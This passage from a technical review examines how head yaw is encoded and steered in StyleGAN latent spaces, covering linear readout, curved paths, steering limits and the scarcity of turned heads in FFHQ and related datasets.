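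*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same concern about components in other image models, which are directions of maximum variance and are not guaranteed to be meaningful. Components also tend to combine properties that occur together. In *PCA-VAE* (2026), a face model built around principal components, moving one way along the eighth component tends to make a face sadder and more masculine, and moving the other way often makes it smile and look more feminine. The paper suggests that this is because these properties occur together in the photographs.

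Principal components also have to be perpendicular, but the best directions for yaw and gender may not be. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They got better, less entangled edits with independent component analysis, a method for finding coordinates that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated.

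### What a straight component can show

Principal component analysis produces straight directions whatever the shape of the data, so a component that turns the head does not show that the generator represents yaw linearly.

Suppose head yaw θ is uniformly distributed between −60° and 60°, and each head's code is (sin θ, cos θ), so the codes lie on an arc. The first principal component is then the sin θ axis, which accounts for 93% of the variance and correlates with yaw at 0.999. The second component accounts for the other 7%, even though only yaw varies. If the codes covered the full circle evenly, each component would account for half the variance.

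Despite the near-perfect correlation, steering along the first component becomes inaccurate at larger angles. A frontal head has the code (0, 1). Moving it 0.26 units along the component gives (0.26, 1), which is close to the correct code for 15°, (0.26, 0.97). Moving it 0.87 units gives (0.87, 1), but the correct code for 60° is (0.87, 0.5). This edited code is off the arc, and the generator may never have learned to produce a face from it.

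On the arc, the first coordinate determines the second, so the two share a lot of information. In real StyleGAN2 codes, Härkönen and colleagues found that pairs of coordinates shared at most 0.3 bits, while each coordinate alone contained 6.9 to 8.7 bits. Each coordinate also had a single-peaked, nearly normal distribution. The codes as a whole therefore don't form an obvious arc.

This is only weak evidence about yaw. Codes vary in many ways besides pose, and that variation could hide a slight bend in the cloud of codes. Even with no bend, yaw could change unevenly along a straight line, or the path that turns a head without changing the person could curve.

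The GANSpace images support one part of the linear picture, that the same vector works for different faces. Härkönen and colleagues write that their rotation edit accurately rotated every head they tested. As with InterFaceGAN, no one has tested whether equal steps produce equal turns.

With truncation at 0.7, head rotation worked well for shifts of up to two standard deviations in either direction, but larger shifts made the images unrealistic. If the coordinate is roughly normal, about 95% of random codes lie within that range, so the edit fails about where codes become rare. This could be because the line leaves a curved set of codes, or because the generator has had little training there. A component for face roundness worked up to 20 standard deviations, but it is the 38th component, so its standard deviation is smaller and the distance is less extreme than it sounds.

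### Head pose in single style channels

A direction in W changes many styles at once, so some researchers edit the styles themselves. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) treats every number in StyleGAN2's styles as a separate control, called a channel. A generator of 1024×1024 images has 9,088 channels, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the conversion to colour. Each channel is a linear function of w, but the 512 numbers in w can't set 9,088 channels independently, so usually no step in W can change one channel alone.

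Wu and colleagues scored how far each number in a code relates to only one property of the face, with 1 as a perfect score. The channels scored 0.75, W scored 0.54 and Z scored 0.31. For 16 of 26 properties, including smiling, grey hair and glasses, they found at least one channel that controls the property by itself.

Head pose was not among the 26. Wu and colleagues also searched for channels that affect a single region, such as the hair or mouth, and found 1,871. Very few were in the early layers, where pose is mostly set. That search would probably miss a pose channel anyway, because turning a head changes many regions at once. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* likewise found channels for opening the mouth, eye direction and the shape of the top of the head.

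The 2025 experiments by He and colleagues provide more direct evidence on pose, although their method is not label-free. They used a pose estimator and a landmark detector to train a network that copies poses and expressions from reference photographs by changing the 4,928 feature-map channels of a smaller StyleGAN2.

They then applied ten different reference photographs to a generated face and listed the 50 channels that changed most each time. The combined list held 94 distinct channels out of a possible 500, and a few, including numbers 448, 518, 645, 747 and 776, recurred across the tests. If the channels are numbered in layer order, all five belong to the first two layers, which have 512 channels each. That fits the other evidence that the early layers set the pose.

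The result suggests that a small set of channels produces much of the change, but it does not identify a channel for yaw. Each edit changed pose and expression together, so some of the recurring channels may control expression. He and colleagues also ranked channels by the raw size of the change, which favours channels whose values are naturally large, whereas Wu and colleagues divided by each channel's standard deviation. Changing the recurring channels one at a time and measuring the head's angle would be a clearer test.

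## How closely distance along a direction tracks the angle

Equal steps along a vector that turns the head may still turn it by unequal amounts. Researchers who call head pose in StyleGAN "linear" can mean any of four claims, each stronger than the last.

1. Separability: a flat boundary divides the codes of left-facing heads from those of right-facing heads.
2. Linear readout: across many different faces, yaw is close to a·d + b, where d is the code's signed distance from the boundary and a and b are constants.
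3. Equal steps: moving a code along n adds the same number of degrees per unit, whichever face it starts from and however far it goes.
4. Straight path: the codes that show one person at every angle, with nothing else changed, lie on a straight line.

Each claim needs its own test. Classification accuracy measures separability, and a plot of yaw against distance for many faces shows whether the readout is linear. Testing whether equal steps produce equal turns requires moving latent codes along the direction and measuring how far the faces turn. Testing whether the path is straight requires latent codes for the same person at many angles.

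The first three claims can hold without the last. Suppose a code has two numbers, w₁ and w₂, where yaw is 10w₁ degrees and jaw width depends on w₂ − 0.1w₁². Yaw is then exactly linear in the code. But to keep the jaw the same while the head turns, w₂ has to rise with the square of w₁, so one person's codes lie on a parabola. Moving 4 units along w₁ alone turns a frontal head by the correct 40° but also changes the jaw. A straight path doesn't guarantee equal steps either, because the codes for equally spaced angles could be unevenly spaced along it.

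### Yaw against distance from the boundary

Nitzan and colleagues provide the main evidence for linear readout. They used InterFaceGAN to find a yaw boundary in the latent space of a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, then plotted the yaw of many faces, as estimated by the pose network WHENet, against the distance of each face's latent code from that boundary. The plot covers about four units and 40° on either side of the boundary, or roughly 10° per unit. A straight line accounts for 92% of the variation in yaw (R² = 0.92). The preprint describes the points as generated faces and the published version as real photographs, but in both cases each point is a different face.

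Zheng and colleagues used regression to find a direction that accounts for a similar 89%, measured with a different pose estimator, so the close fit doesn't depend on one method or estimator.

A boundary can separate left-facing from right-facing heads accurately even if distance from it doesn't track the angle. Nitzan and colleagues fitted the same kind of boundary to other numerical descriptions of the photographs. With features from a network trained to tell left from right, the boundary classified 91% of validation images correctly, and with raw pixels 87%, compared with 93% for StyleGAN codes. But distances from these other boundaries predicted yaw much less accurately, and in some tests they did worse than guessing the average yaw for every face. StyleGAN's codes preserve the size of the angle, presumably because the generator has to draw a head at 10° differently from one at 30°.

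Inverting a real photograph gives a W+ code with 18 parts, one per layer, and so 18 distances from the same boundary. Distances in the early layers follow yaw most closely, and the second layer's distance follows it best. Steering also has the most effect in the early layers.

Nitzan and colleagues combined the 18 distances into one weighted sum and found the weights without labels. They moved a code along n and generated the turned face. Then, starting from the original code, they adjusted its 18 parts separately, in small steps, to reproduce the turned face. They gave the largest weights to the parts that changed most. With few labelled photographs, the weighted distance predicted yaw better than the second layer alone or a regression on all 18 distances, but the regression did equally well with a thousand.

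In *StyleAlign*, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues (2021) retrained a human-face generator on dogs and cats, then estimated yaw from distances in the first four layers, using a formula fitted only to human faces. The estimated angles looked reasonable by eye, but there were no measured angles to compare them with.

Distance along a direction may track yaw more closely than it tracks some other properties, such as age. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025) warns that latent codes may not vary linearly with age in years and may depend on other things, such as how old someone looks. However, Nitzan and colleagues found no advantage in fitting a curve for age either.

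### A line or a curve

To check whether the relationship between distance and yaw bends, Nitzan and colleagues also predicted yaw with polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 5, which can follow curves. With few labelled photographs the line was more accurate, as expected, because flexible curves fit the errors in a small sample. But the polynomials did no better even with a thousand labels, so there can't be a strong bend in the range where most of the faces lie.

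That range is narrow. The photographs came from CelebA-HQ, a selection from the larger CelebA collection. Asperti, Colasuonno and Guerra (2023), in *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation*, measured yaw throughout CelebA. More than 40% of the heads were within 10° of the front, and only 4.48% were turned by more than 40°. (In a similar test on cars, Nitzan and colleagues discarded all views beyond 90°.)

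With a thousand labels, the line's average error on CelebA-HQ was 2.97°. If the errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation was about 3.7°. If the R² of 0.92 was calculated on the same photographs, the yaw angles in them had a standard deviation of about 13°.

A relation that fails badly at large distances could pass this test. Suppose distances have a standard deviation of 1.3 and

yaw = 11d − 0.1d³ (in degrees)

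plus random errors with a standard deviation of 3.7°. The first unit turns a frontal head by 10.9°. But yaw peaks at 44°, about six units from the boundary, and beyond that the head turns back towards the front. The best straight line for these faces would have a typical error of 3.74°, compared with 3.70° for the correct curve. Nobody would notice the difference on a chart of average errors, because so few faces lie far from the boundary.

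### Calibration from two labelled faces

A straight line has only two unknowns, so two labelled photographs are enough to convert distances into degrees. For example, if one face has a distance of −1.5 and a yaw of −17°, and another has a distance of 2 and a yaw of 18°, then the yaw in degrees is 10 times the distance, minus 2.

- The slope is a = (18 − (−17)) / (2 − (−1.5)) = 35/3.5 = 10° per unit.
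- The constant is b = 18 − 10 × 2 = −2°.
- A third face, at a distance of 3, therefore has an estimated yaw of 10 × 3 − 2 = 28°.

With this constant, frontal faces are 0.2 units from the boundary, not on it.

The slope estimate is more accurate when the labelled faces are far apart along the direction. If each face deviates from the line by about 3.7°, two faces 3.5 units apart give a slope with a typical error of 1.5° per unit. If they are only half a unit apart, the typical error is 10.5° per unit, as large as the slope itself. Nitzan and colleagues therefore recommend computing all the distances first, which needs no yaw labels, and then labelling faces that are well spread out.

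They also advise choosing faces from the middle 95% of distances rather than the most extreme ones, even though the extremes are farthest apart. A photograph at the edge may be unusual in other ways, which makes its code less reliable. This is sensible for estimating yaw in ordinary portraits, but the slope then comes from faces near the middle, so using it to steer a head to a large angle is extrapolation.

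With few labels, the calibrated readout was more accurate than the specialised pose estimators in the comparison, and it remained competitive with up to a thousand labels. The 2.97° error is an average, and the reported standard deviation of 2.76°, presumably across photographs, suggests that some faces had much larger errors.

### Faces steered to known distances

The preprint of LARGE also claims that each unit along n changes the property by a roughly fixed amount. But the plot of yaw against distance compares different faces rather than following one face as it turns. One other experiment in the preprint does use steered faces.

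Nitzan and colleagues drew random codes and moved each by a random α between −9 and 9, the widest range over which they saw no loss of image quality. They used the calibrated formula to label each new face with a yaw, and trained several image networks on 45,000 of these faces. The best network had an average error of 3.23° on CelebA-HQ, close to the readout's 2.97°.

If the heads had turned by very different amounts from their labels, the network would have learned wrong angles. Its good performance on CelebA-HQ is therefore indirect evidence that, at moderate angles, equal steps along the direction turn the head by equal amounts. The evidence is weak at large angles, because a network could be badly wrong about strongly turned heads and still do well on that dataset.

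The labels of the most strongly steered faces are somewhat doubtful. At 10° per unit, moving a frontal face by 9 units should turn it to 90°, a full profile, but Leimkühler and Drettakis reported only frontal and moderately oblique views from StyleGAN. The distances in the two experiments may have different scales, which would change this estimate. The preprint also describes computing the label from α alone, which is exact only if the face was frontal to begin with. Nitzan and colleagues don't report running a pose estimator on the steered images, which would have settled the question.

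### Two yaw directions that differ at large angles

Kwak, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Injecting 3D Perception of Controllable NeRF-GAN into StyleGAN*, object that the linear relation in LARGE "is not always guaranteed". They had built SURF-GAN, a generator that represents a face in three dimensions and can show it from any requested camera angle. They used its images to train yaw and pitch directions for StyleGAN2:

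1. Generate one face from a random angle, from the front and from a target angle, with yaws up to 45° and pitches up to 30° either way.
2. Use an encoder to find a W+ code for each of the three images.
3. Train a small network to convert the code for the random angle into the frontal code.
4. Train directions that lead from the frontal code to the code for the target angle.

Only the first four of a code's 18 parts change. In step 4, Kwak and colleagues learned five nearly perpendicular "sub-directions" for yaw and five for pitch, because they had noticed that several perpendicular directions can turn the head.

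This observation is consistent with a linear readout. If yaw in degrees were 10w₁ + 10w₂, moving one unit along either axis would add 10°, even though the axes are perpendicular. With a linear readout, moving in any direction changes yaw unless that direction is perpendicular to the direction of steepest change.

The behavior of two of the sub-directions at larger angles does contradict it. They had almost the same effect over small turns, but when Kwak and colleagues moved codes farther, the images and the detected angles differed, and one direction contributed more to large turns than the other.

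With an exactly linear readout this couldn't happen. Yaw would be g·w + c for some fixed vector g, so s units along a direction d would add s(g·d) degrees. Two directions that matched for small s would have the same g·d, and would match for every s. The linear relation must therefore fail along at least one of the two directions. For example, suppose

yaw = 10w₁ + 20 tanh(w₂/2)

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1. Half a unit along w₁ adds 5.0° and half a unit along w₂ adds 4.9°, which would look the same in pictures. Four units add 40° along w₁ but only 19° along w₂.

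This is a good counterexample to the claim that a linear readout holds everywhere, but it is a single illustration, with no measurements of how often such differences occur or how large they are. Kwak and colleagues also trained the five sub-directions to work together, so one of them used alone may fail sooner than a direction trained to turn the head by itself.

### The sub-directions add up to one direction

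Using five sub-directions might suggest that the path through latent space can bend. For a change in yaw alone, the formula that Kwak and colleagues use is

w_θ = w₀ + θl₁d₁ + θl₂d₂ + … + θl₅d₅

Here w₀ is the frontal code, θ is the requested yaw, d₁ to d₅ are the sub-directions, and l₁ to l₅ are learned constants. Every term contains the same θ, so it can be taken outside a bracket:

w_θ = w₀ + θ(l₁d₁ + l₂d₂ + … + l₅d₅) = w₀ + θy

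The sum in the bracket is one fixed vector, y, so the code for 40° is exactly twice as far from the frontal code as the code for 20°, and in the same direction. Splitting y into five parts may affect training, but it can't produce a path that a single vector couldn't. A curved path would need the parts to grow at different rates, for example θd₁ + θ²d₂.

The method therefore steers along a straight line in equal steps, and does so fairly accurately. Its pose error, the average difference between requested and detected angles, was 0.0424. Kwak and colleagues don't give a unit, but if the figure is in radians, the error is about 2.4°. On the same assumption, the error was 2.2° for π-GAN, which represents the face in three dimensions, and 3.2° to 5.5° for three other controllable generators.

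This is better evidence for equal steps than the plot in LARGE, because it compares requested angles with angles measured in the resulting images, though it is still an average over many faces. Step 3 also helps, because every turn starts from a code that a network has already made frontal. Bounareli and colleagues likewise got small pose errors from directions trained on edited images. Both results indicate that a fixed direction can add nearly equal degrees per step over moderate angles if it is trained to do so, but an InterFaceGAN boundary is not trained this way.

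### Many faces or one face

Nitzan and colleagues show that a line predicts yaw well for ordinary portraits, most of which are nearly frontal. Kwak and colleagues show that the angle can stop changing linearly with distance when the code moves far along a direction. The made-up cubic relation above would produce both results, so the two papers disagree less than the objection suggests.

A fit across many faces can also hide differences between them. Suppose that half of all faces turn by 8° per unit and the other half by 12°, and that distances again have a standard deviation of 1.3. One line with a slope of 10° per unit would still account for 96% of the variation in yaw, more than the line in LARGE does, because most faces are close to the boundary, where the two slopes give similar angles. But moving a frontal face by four units would turn it by 32° for some people and 48° for others.

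In the shifts that Bounareli and colleagues measured, a line accounts for about 80% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.9), compared with 92% in LARGE. The lower figure is consistent with faces responding differently to the same shift, although the generators and directions also differed. A more direct test would move many faces along a direction in equal steps, measure the yaw after each step and fit a separate line for each face. This would show whether the slope varies between faces and where each face's yaw stops following its line.

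*On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) tested a different edit, zooming in, on BigGAN. Moving the latent code in a straight line changed the picture by less than the target amount. A curved path came closer to the target but gave less realistic pictures. An edit can therefore look realistic and still be the wrong size, which is another reason to measure the angle as well as inspect the image.

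### Codes for one face at many angles

Accurate angles are not evidence that the path is straight in the sense of the fourth claim. In the jaw example, steering produced exactly the right yaw but made the face look like a different person. A direct test would take latent codes for one person at many known angles and check whether the codes lie on a straight line.

Kwak and colleagues could have measured how far the codes for a turning head stray from a straight line, because SURF-GAN can show the same face from any angle and their encoder finds a code for each view. Their training penalises this distance, but they don't report how large it remained or whether it grew with the angle. Any such test would also have to separate a real bend in the path from the encoder's errors.

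The closest comparison comes from Asperti and colleagues, who used a diffusion model rather than a GAN. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step, and the starting noise acts as the latent code. The team grouped CelebA photographs by yaw, usually in steps of 10°, averaged the codes in each group and fitted lines through the averages.

The direction fitted to heads between −40° and 0° was very different from the one fitted to heads between 0° and 40°. The similarity between directions fell steadily as the ranges they were fitted to moved apart. Asperti and colleagues got their best images with two lines, one for each side. More segments would have followed the bend better, but each step lost some of the person's features.

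These average codes clearly don't lie on one straight line. But they are averages over different people, so they don't trace the path of a single face. Many noise patterns can also lead to the same picture in a diffusion model, and it is hard to control which one an encoder produces. The result shows that yaw can follow a bent path in a face generator, but it is weak evidence about StyleGAN.

*StyleFlow* (2020) edits StyleGAN faces along curved paths and gets better results than InterFaceGAN and GANSpace, which use straight ones. Its results were still better than those of all the competing methods when a straight approximation replaced the curved path, so much of the advantage must come from something other than curvature. One possible reason is that StyleFlow chooses the direction separately for each face, as *Expressive Talking Head Video Encoding in StyleGAN2 Latent-Space* (2022) points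 out. Each person's codes could then lie close to a line even if no single direction suited everyone.

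## How far the head turns, and the part played by training photographs

StyleGAN rarely generates heads turned as far as profile. Any figure for the maximum angle depends on which images it describes, and three ranges are easy to confuse.

- The data range is the range of angles in the training photographs.
- The sample range is the range of angles in faces generated from random codes. It depends on truncation, which brings heads closer to the front.
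- The steering range is the range of angles that a head can reach when its code moves along a direction, for as long as the picture still looks like a real face.

A generator might never reproduce the rarest poses in its training photographs, which would make the sample range narrower than the data range. Steering can move a latent code into regions that random sampling almost never reaches, so the steering range can be wider than the sample range. The steering range is the hardest to measure because someone has to decide when a face no longer looks real.

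### The angles in FFHQ

*GRAM* (2021), which introduces a generator that represents faces in three dimensions, used a face-reconstruction program to estimate the pose in every FFHQ photograph. Normal distributions fitted to the results had standard deviations of 0.3 radians (about 17°) for yaw and 0.15 radians (about 9°) for pitch. *GRAM-HD* (2022), which describes a high-resolution generator of the same kind, gives the same figures, but it used the same reconstruction method, so this is not an independent check.

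If yaw followed that normal distribution exactly, centred on zero, FFHQ's 70,000 photographs would divide up as follows.

| Yaw to either side | Share of photographs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10° | 44% | about 31,000 |
| More than 30° | 8% | about 5,700 |
| More than 40° | 2% | about 1,400 |
| More than 60° | 0.05% | about 34 |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because a normal curve fitted to all the photographs mainly reflects the many nearly frontal ones. For example, a normal distribution with as many nearly frontal heads as CelebA would put at most 3.6% beyond 40°, but Asperti and colleagues counted 4.48%. *PanoHead* (2023) describes FFHQ's yaws as falling mainly between 0° and 60° to either side, which also allows for more strongly turned heads than the table does. Full profiles are very rare by either account.

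Head pose measurements are also least reliable at the far end of the distribution. For *EFHQ*, a collection of faces in extreme poses, Dao, Vu and colleagues ran three pose estimators on the same video frames. The estimators returned yaws of −46°, −29° and −50° for one turned head, and pitches of 54°, 0° and 7° for a face that was finally labelled frontal. Dao and colleagues therefore sorted faces into broad categories by majority vote and had people review the results.

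### Why FFHQ has so few profiles

Karras and colleagues note that FFHQ inherits Flickr's biases. One of these is presumably that people look at the camera in portraits.

The software that prepared the photographs then made the shortage worse, because it could only align faces it had first detected. *LPFF* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Dlib, the face detector used for FFHQ, is nearly unable to detect strongly turned heads. Any profile that Dlib missed was left out of the collection. Karras and colleagues used human checkers at the end, but only to remove statues, paintings and photographs of photographs, so the checkers did not restore the missing profiles.

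Wu and colleagues built a different pipeline to find such heads:

1. Collect 155,720 portraits from Flickr and drop any that are already in FFHQ.
2. Run Dlib on the rest, and a second detector on photographs in which Dlib finds no face. This gave 506,262 aligned faces, presumably because many photographs show several people.
3. Estimate how densely FFHQ covers each combination of yaw and pitch, and keep only faces in the sparsely covered regions. This left 208,543.
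4. Discard faces that are blurred, too small or badly reconstructed in 3D. This left 19,590.

In step 3, about two faces in five had a pose that is rare in FFHQ, so turned heads seem to be common on Flickr. The proportion may be inflated, since step 1 removed photographs that Dlib had already handled well, and people in the background of a group photograph often look away from the camera. Step 4 then discarded more than nine in ten of the remaining faces, because large, sharp pictures of turned heads are uncommon.

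Photographing people in a studio avoids the detection problem but limits the number of faces. *High Fidelity Face Manipulation with Extreme Poses and Expressions* (2019) calls the range of poses in FFHQ and CelebA-HQ inadequate and presents a collection of 120,283 pictures of 479 people, taken every 15° from −90° to +90°. A generator trained on this collection alone would have a wide range of angles to learn from but few different faces.

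Later projects sometimes narrow the range of poses in their data further to suit the generator. *Pose and Facial Expression Transfer by using StyleGAN* started with interview videos of about 6,000 people in a wide range of poses, then removed the extreme poses because StyleGAN would have difficulty generating them.

### The range of random faces

Leimkühler and Drettakis measured the sample range of StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. They generated 10,000 random faces at a truncation of ψ = 0.5, estimated the positions of the eyes and mouth in three dimensions, and converted these positions to a yaw θ and a pitch φ for each face. They then smoothed the 10,000 points into a density map, drew the contour where the density falls to 1% of its peak, and fitted one parabola to the top of the contour and one to the bottom. In degrees, the two curves are

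φ = −0.024θ² + 20.00

φ = 0.010θ² − 14.60

Nearly all the faces lie between them. (For a two-dimensional normal distribution, a contour at 1% of the peak encloses 99% of the points.) For a head with no yaw, both θ² terms vanish and pitch runs from −14.6° to 20°. The curves meet where

−0.024θ² + 20.00 = 0.010θ² − 14.60

so 0.034θ² = 34.60, which gives θ² ≈ 1,018 and θ ≈ ±31.9°. Random faces at this truncation therefore turn by up to about 32° to either side, far short of a profile. The range of pitch shrinks as the head turns.

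| Yaw to either side | Lowest pitch | Highest pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −14.6° | 20.0° |
| 10° | −13.6° | 17.6° |
| 20° | −10.6° | 10.4° |
| 30° | −5.6° | −1.6° |

The region is shaped like an eye, so separate limits for yaw and pitch would be misleading. A head can have a yaw of 25° with no pitch, or a pitch of 15° with no yaw, but not both at once.

Truncation accounts for much of the narrowness of the ±32° range. If yaw is proportional to a code's displacement from the average, a truncation of 0.5 halves every angle, and the limit without truncation would be 64°, close to the 60° that *PanoHead* gives for FFHQ itself. This estimate is rough because the evidence for proportionality comes mostly from nearly frontal heads, but it suggests that untruncated samples cover much of the data range and that the generator can turn a head farther than 32°.

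In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) directly compared generated faces with training photographs. They used two collections of faces from a GAN trained on FFHQ and one from a StyleGAN2 trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,414 pictures from the web. They concluded that the generated faces and the training photographs have similar distributions of head position, age, gender and ethnicity. The comparison is coarse because they sorted yaw into five classes 22.5° apart, and their pose estimator was wrong by 8.3° on average in a test on other photographs. A generator that lost only the last few degrees of the range in its training data would look the same as one that reproduced the full range.

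Leimkühler and Drettakis use the two parabolas as a working limit. When a viewer asks for an angle outside them, their system generates the nearest view inside and warps it using a 3D model of the person's head. This precaution is sensible in a product that has to look right every time, but the limit is too strict for describing how far steering can turn a head, because it was measured only on random samples. Kwak and colleagues, for example, trained their directions on yaws of up to 45°.

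### Retraining StyleGAN with more turned heads

A narrow data range and a limited steering range could occur together without one causing the other. The straight path might fail at large angles whatever the training photographs contain. *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN* proposed adding more varied angles to the training photographs as a remedy for deformed profiles, and Wu and colleagues later did this with LPFF. They compared three generators, all of the StyleGAN2-ADA type, a version of StyleGAN2 designed to cope with limited data:

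- one trained on FFHQ alone
- one trained from scratch on FFHQ plus the 19,590 LPFF photographs, which make up 22% of the combined set
- a copy of the second, trained further on a version of the combined set that repeats photographs with rare poses up to six times.

For each generator, they labelled random faces as turned one way or the other, found a yaw direction with the InterFaceGAN method, and moved random latent codes the same distance along it. The generator trained on FFHQ alone produced side faces that no longer looked like real human faces. The other two generators, trained with the added photographs, produced plausible heads at large angles.

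The three generators share an architecture and a method for finding the direction, and differ mainly in their training photographs, so the result is good evidence that missing photographs cause at least part of the failure. All three edits also followed straight lines, which suggests that a straight direction need not fail at the angles where it does in FFHQ models.

But the test shows much less about how far the steering range grew. Wu and colleagues judged the faces by eye and didn't report their angles in degrees or how many of them failed. Moving codes "the same distance" is also not quite a fair comparison, because each generator has its own latent space and its own yaw direction. Suppose codes have a standard deviation of 1 along the yaw direction in the FFHQ model and 1.5 in the model with added photographs. A move of four units is then four standard deviations in the first but about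 2.7 in the second, so the second code is less extreme for its generator. Wu and colleagues declined to compare some quality scores between the models because the latent spaces differ.

A better test would move each code in small steps until the face becomes distorted and record the yaw of the last undistorted image. This would give each generator's steering range in degrees, so generators could be compared even if their latent spaces differ in scale.

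All three generators also changed the person's identity as the head turned. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the steering method, which does nothing to separate yaw from other properties. If so, adding photographs of turned heads can make side faces realistic without preserving the person's identity. The new photographs are also biased. People in the combined collection smile more often when they face the camera, so a direction that turns the head is likely to change the smile too.

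The wider range of poses did not reduce picture quality much. Wu and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Each generator scored well against its own training set: 2.7 for FFHQ alone, 3.4 with LPFF added and 3.8 with rare poses repeated. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the training sets differ, but they show that all three generators trained successfully.

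The added photographs also helped with inversion. Wu and colleagues took strongly turned portraits from two other photography websites and searched W+ for codes that reproduce them. The generators trained with LPFF gave fewer artifacts in the reconstructions and after edits, and the one whose training data repeated rare poses did best. They also retrained EG3D, a generator that takes the camera angle as an input, and found that it produced better faces at large angles.

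### A larger collection of extreme poses

LPFF is small because good photographs of turned heads are hard to find. Dao and colleagues instead built EFHQ from video frames, since people turn their heads as they talk. It contains up to 450,000 frames from about 5,000 clips. For training image generators, they selected 42,671 frames with evenly spread poses and added them to FFHQ. Turned heads make up 38% of the combined set, compared with 22% when LPFF is added to FFHQ.

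They trained StyleGAN2-ADA on this mixture and compared it with a generator trained with LPFF. Each row of the table gives one generator's FID against both sets of real pictures.

| Training set | FID on FFHQ + LPFF | FID on FFHQ + EFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ + LPFF | 3.43 | 8.26 |
| FFHQ + EFHQ | 7.04 | 3.44 |

Both generators match their own training set about equally well, and both do at least twice as badly on the other's training set. One would expect this if random samples closely follow the training pictures, including their mix of poses. Some of the gap probably comes from style, because video frames don't look quite like Flickr photographs.

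The EFHQ generator does slightly better on the unfamiliar set, and the profiles that Dao and colleagues show from it have less noise around the eyes and nose. However, these results come from random samples, not from codes moved along a yaw direction, so they do not show whether EFHQ extends the steering range further than LPFF does.

### Dataset variety and other kinds of steering

Latent directions for edits other than head pose also have a limited range. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola found directions in BigGAN that zoom in, shift the object or change the brightness. Past a certain point along each direction, the picture either became unrealistic or stopped changing. For example, zooming in enlarged a Persian cat only up to a certain size.

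The limits differed between kinds of object, and Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were responsible. A direction for colour could turn a red sports car blue but could not recolour a fire engine, and nearly all the fire engines in the photographs are red. To test the idea, they drew on 100 kinds of object, or classes, for each edit:

1. Measure how much the property varies among the real photographs of a class, for instance how much the size of the object in the frame varies. Call the standard deviation σ.
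2. Generate 200 pictures of that class with the code moved one way along the direction and 200 with it moved the other way, using the same distance for every class.
3. Take the difference Δμ between the average size in the two groups.
4. Correlate σ with Δμ across the classes.

Steering changed the size of laptops much more than the size of robins, which vary less in size in the training photographs. The correlation between variation in the photographs and the change from steering was positive for every edit, whether steering followed a fixed direction or a path that could curve.

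| Edit | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Horizontal shift | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical shift | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Zoom | 0.37 | 0.60 |

With a straight path, the variety of the photographs has a real but moderate effect, accounting for between 8% and 35% of the differences between classes. Errors in measuring the objects would lower the correlations, and other causes may also contribute. Letting the path curve strengthened the link with the photographs for three of the four edits, whereas it should have weakened the link if the limits came from forcing a curved change onto a straight line.

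Classes differ in many ways besides variety, so Jahanian and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained two versions of a small GAN that draws handwritten digits, one of them with extra copies of the digits that they had shifted, zoomed or rotated. When they steered the ordinary version far, the digits became patchy. The version trained with the extra copies kept them intact over larger changes. Training the generator and the direction together worked better still. The same methods failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, so the success with digits may not carry over to harder pictures.

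This remedy, at least in its simple form, is not available for yaw. A program can shift, enlarge or recolour a photograph of a face, or mirror it to supply a right turn for every left turn, but the program cannot show an ear that the camera did not record. Jahanian and colleagues tried a kind of 3D rotation, but it tilts the whole picture as a flat plane, which foreshortens the face without showing any more of its side. Wu and colleagues and Dao and colleagues therefore had to collect new pictures.

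### Profiles from a generator trained on few of them

Shen and colleagues were more optimistic in the first InterFaceGAN paper. They noticed that their pose direction produced profile faces even though the training set had too few extreme poses, and wrote that a GAN is "capable of imagining" what profiles should look like. They said the same of glasses, which they could add to many faces although few people in the photographs wear them. But Leimkühler and Drettakis hold that such methods cannot go beyond the span of the training data.

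The two positions are closer than they sound, because the training photographs include some strongly turned heads, though few. Shen and colleagues made the remark about PGGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, which has 30,000 portraits. If CelebA-HQ has the same share of strongly turned heads as the full CelebA collection, about 1,300 of its portraits have a yaw of more than 40°. That may be enough for the generator to learn roughly what the side of a face looks like, and steering can then apply this to people whom the photographs show only from the front. Recombining pose and identity goes beyond copying the training photographs, but it doesn't require the generator to produce a view that they never show.

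Shen and colleagues also gave no angles, and people use the word "profile" loosely. A face at 50° or 60° can look like a profile in a row of small pictures even though the far eye is still partly visible. Their observation doesn't contradict the broken side faces in the LPFF comparison, because the two involve different generators and photographs, and probably different angles.

Generators can go beyond the range of their training data for some properties. Jahanian and colleagues produced green faces with StyleGAN, although the training photographs contain none. Tinting a face is easier than turning it, presumably because the same colour shift works across the whole picture and leaves the shapes unchanged. A turn from 60° to 90° has to hide one eye, reveal the ear and redraw the outline of the nose, and a set of frontal portraits contains no examples of these changes.

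It is still unclear how many photographs of turned heads a generator needs. LPFF's 19,590 photographs were enough to make a visible difference, but Wu and colleagues did not try smaller numbers. One could train generators with 500, 2,000 and 8,000 of the same photographs and measure the largest angle at which each still produces a good image. This would show whether the steering range grows steadily with the number of photographs or jumps once a few are present.

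## What happens to a latent code moved far along a line

Retraining with LPFF showed that missing photographs cause part of the failure at large angles, but the position of the latent code may matter too. A code moved far enough along a line ends up in a region that contains almost none of the codes the generator received during training, so the generator has not learned what to draw there.

### Where random codes lie in Z

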